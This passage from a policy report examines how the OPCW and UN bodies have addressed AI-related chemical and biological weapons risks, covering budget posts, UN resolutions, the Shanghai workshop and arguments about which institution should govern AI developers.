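The session report does not list individual posts, but this one was very likely kept, because Korczynski welcomed "the creation of the post of an AI Advisor" in a statement the following March. He also welcomed a second post, for an adviser on biochemistry and science policy. His statement does not show that anyone had started work in either post.

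Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on the budget, but this is weak evidence that it objected to the AI post, because it had done the same with the revised budget for 2025 (OPCW, 2024). Approval of the post is equally weak evidence of what states think about regulating AI. They approved the budget as a whole, and an adviser can help the Secretariat use AI or understand its risks without any change to the rules that governments follow.

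### After March 2026

The Council met in October 2026 for the first time under Dallafior. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of OPCW papers, lists a report of that session and two of its decisions, one on the draft budget for 2027 and the other on an agreement with Ireland about the OPCW's legal privileges. Neither decision's title mentions AI.

It is unclear from the titles in the catalogue what, if anything, the Council decided about AI in July and October 2026, or the Conference in November. The two decisions are numbered 1 and 3, so another may be missing. By its own description, the catalogue is incomplete, and new documents may take time to appear. Its latest entry is dated 2 November, before the Conference met. The 2027 budget was due to go to the Conference for adoption, so states had a chance to add money for the expert group's recommendations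 or to reconsider the AI post.

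## How do these statements connect with UN discussions of AI and weapons of mass destruction?

The OPCW and the United Nations have mostly discussed AI separately, though a few of their staff and experts have taken part in each other's events, and UN publications describe some of the OPCW's work. The UN's resolutions on AI are mainly about armed forces, nuclear weapons and civilian uses, and the danger that Arias described does not clearly fall under any of these.

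### A partner outside the UN

The OPCW is not a UN agency. It works with the UN under an agreement that the two signed on 17 October 2000 and that came into force in 2001, according to the OPCW. In the agreement, which is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization* (2001), the UN recognises the OPCW as an "independent, autonomous international organization". A General Assembly resolution on AI therefore cannot by itself give OPCW inspectors new powers.

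The UN and the OPCW promise to cooperate on any matter that may relate to the Convention's purpose, and this promise is broad enough to include AI. The Director-General keeps the UN informed of the OPCW's routine activities, and reports regularly to the General Assembly and the Security Council as the OPCW's Executive Council mandates. The Executive Council must also bring especially grave and urgent cases directly to both bodies.

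The UN and the OPCW may each propose items for the other's agenda. When the General Assembly or the Security Council adopts a resolution relevant to the Convention, the UN Secretary-General sends it to the Director-General, who must show it to the appropriate OPCW bodies and report back on what action, if any, they decide to take. The UN could use these rules to raise AI at the OPCW, but the OPCW's Council put emerging technologies on its regular agenda by its own decision.

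Under the agreement, the Director-General may take part, without a vote, in the General Assembly's committees, including the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Director-General needs an invitation to speak to the Security Council, and may then supply information only as the Executive Council has mandated. A general warning about AI is therefore much easier to deliver in the First Committee than in the Security Council.

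### Where the two have met on AI

The clearest OPCW warning at a UN event came on 25 October 2024, the day after the Rabat conference ended, when representatives of five disarmament bodies spoke on a panel in New York alongside the First Committee's meetings. According to C4ISRNET, Hong Li of the OPCW warned that chatbots based on large language models, such as ChatGPT, could help terrorists or rogue states find instructions for making chemical weapons.

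Arias mostly spoke of software that designs new molecules, while Li was concerned about access to knowledge that already exists. The danger Li described requires less inventive software, but someone with instructions would still have to make the chemical, which Arias consistently described as the difficult part. In the reported remarks, Li gave no evidence of how much a language model helps compared with a textbook or an internet search.

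Li also warned that people could easily adapt cheap farm drones, which already carry tanks and sprayers, to deliver chemical weapons. The UN Secretary-General had raised a similar concern three months earlier in *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024). The similarity is not evidence that either organisation influenced the other, since the risk is obvious enough that each could have identified it independently.

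Other speakers described AI as a tool for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into bombs, uses AI to analyse surveillance video. If someone unexpectedly moves a cask of radioactive material, the software can alert a human. The agency has also trained models to search news, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of secret nuclear work. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to interpret data from its worldwide network of stations.

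Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the panel that AI combined with other technologies could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, and that existing disarmament arrangements needed to adapt. Her view was close to Arias's. But the panel was a side event, so governments in the First Committee did not have to respond.

The UN also took part in the workshop that the OPCW and China held in Shanghai in June 2025. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 participants from 28 member states. It lists the UN among those who shared expertise, but does not identify the UN office or describe its contribution. In the session on terrorism, someone cited the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy as an example of how countries can coordinate prevention and response. The workshop is the best evidence of practical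 cooperation on AI between the two organisations, although it was a training event rather than a negotiation.

In an October 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China cited the Shanghai workshop and called for better "security governance" of chemical weapons under new technological conditions. This connects the OPCW's work on AI with a UN debate, but China was speaking for itself, not for the OPCW.

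UN publications provide weaker links. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, described the OPCW's work on AI and the Rabat conference in its yearbook for 2024. In his July 2024 report, the Secretary-General warned that people could misuse language models to create new weapons, but noted that experts still disagreed about how much open-source models would help them. He also described the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but in a separate section from the warning. The section on biology and chemistry does not discuss AI-designed chemicals, even though Arias had raised them in The Hague nine months earlier.

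The OPCW's contact with the Security Council has often been about Syria. On 10 March 2026, the day Arias told the Executive Council about the AI group's report, the Security Council heard a briefing on the OPCW's work in Syria. Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), describes two sites that Syria might have to declare and visits that the OPCW had put on hold because of the conflict in the region.

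It is unclear whether the OPCW has raised AI with the Security Council or its committee on Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The committee would be a natural audience for Arias's warning about small groups with cheap equipment, and its work also covers countries that have not joined the Convention.

### The UN's own decisions on AI

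When the Secretary-General reported in July 2024, no UN negotiating process dealt specifically with the responsible use of military AI. That November, the First Committee approved its first draft resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions. According to the United Nations' summary, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft listed arms races, miscalculation and "proliferation to non-State actors" among the possible risks.

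The Secretary-General published the UN's first report on military AI in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The General Assembly adopted a second resolution that December, by 167 votes to 5. The United States had not opposed the 2024 draft, but it joined Russia in opposing the 2025 draft in committee that November (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

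The second resolution created a series of informal exchanges in Geneva, after which UNODA gives the First Committee a factual summary. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described the first meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The exchanges are about how armed forces use AI, for example to choose targets. They might cover a state's use of AI to develop a chemical weapon, but a terrorist group's misuse of medical software would fit less obviously.

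Another resolution from December 2025 demands that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated the weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The demand does not transfer well to chemical weapons, because the Convention already forbids its members to have any.

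The UN has handled civilian AI separately. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on how to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the decision as resolution 79/325. The panel and the OPCW's scientists both study what AI can do, but weapons are an awkward subject for the panel because it focuses on civilian AI.

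That agreement had weakened by November 2026. Russia proposed a resolution that month supporting the panel and the dialogue, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that the text excludes military uses and was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

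The UN discusses military and civilian AI separately, so it could overlook the danger that worries the OPCW. Someone who uses drug-discovery software to find a poison is misusing a civilian tool to make a weapon, perhaps with no army involved. Participants in either set of talks could address this, but each group has reason to leave it to the other.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework could cover chemical weapons, but his call is not binding, so governments would have to agree to create it and to include those weapons.

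### What biological weapons lack

Two weeks later, in a video message on 7 December to states in the Biological Weapons Convention, Guterres said that AI and other advances were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he complained that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance.

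The OPCW has inspectors, a Scientific Advisory Board, and a division that trains and assists member states. These institutions helped it respond to AI fairly quickly. The expert group on AI, for example, produced its final report in about fifteen months. By contrast, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to discuss a scientific review mechanism, among other improvements, and their working group was still meeting in December 2026.

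Some experts hope that AI, which could threaten the biological treaty, could also help verify compliance with it. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, prepared for the First Committee, Lentzos (2025) described AI-based approaches as part of a renewed interest in verification. But software that finds suspicious patterns is of limited use without an agreed procedure for following them up. If AI flagged something odd in a chemical declaration, the OPCW could ask the state about it or check during an inspection, whereas the biological treaty has no inspectorate to do this.

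Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. In its account of the Shanghai workshop, the OPCW warns that drug-discovery tools could help people design toxins and proteins as well as other toxic chemicals. Developing a new toxin as a weapon could therefore break both treaties, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors.

The OPCW's advantages are much smaller when the problem is the AI itself. Its inspectors check chemicals, records and industrial sites, and have no mandate to test a language model, examine a company's safety measures or read what users have asked a chatbot. A state could in principle request a challenge inspection of a software company it suspected of helping to develop a chemical weapon, but that would be an investigation of a suspected breach, not routine supervision of AI developers.

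The OPCW can reach AI developers only through governments. The national laws that the Convention requires could apply to someone who knowingly uses or supplies AI for a chemical weapon. The Secretariat is considering using AI to check draft national laws against the Convention's basic requirements. Participants in Shanghai wanted guidelines on AI that fit the Convention. Either measure could help governments with weak laws or little expertise, but regulating companies would be up to those governments.

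### The Hague or a wider body?

The legal argument for dealing with chemical risks in The Hague is that the Convention's ban already covers AI-designed weapons, so countries do not need a new treaty. The OPCW also has chemists who can judge whether a proposed molecule would work, whether a small group could make it, and what equipment that would take. Without those judgments, it is hard to tell from a list of toxic structures how serious the danger is.

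The UN's votes suggest that a general agreement on AI would be hard to reach, but the OPCW's members are divided too. China praised the Shanghai workshop in a First Committee statement, but in the same statement it objected to attributing chemical attacks in ways that go beyond the Convention's mandate. A proposal to give the Secretariat new powers over AI could meet the same objection. The OPCW's members have also discussed emerging technologies repeatedly without trying to agree on any rules, so moving the subject to the OPCW would not guarantee faster action.

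One argument for a wider body is that the same language model can answer questions about chemistry, biology and computer security, and a company may make it safer in one area but not in the others. The Secretary-General's report of July 2024 noted that AI development was concentrated in a few countries and mostly in private companies. One body that dealt with those companies could look at all the risks together, including biological ones that no inspectorate covers. Gunter Sautter, a German arms control official, said at the Berlin conference in 2024 that export controls might have to change too, according to The National.

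A wider body seems better suited to setting rules for AI developers, and the OPCW to judging what a model's abilities mean for chemical weapons. The 2000 agreement already allows them to cooperate on this. They would need to handle the results carefully, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a nerve agent could itself be dangerous. The agreement allows each organisation to withhold information that its confidentiality rules protect, so governments would have to work out in advance how much the OPCW could share.
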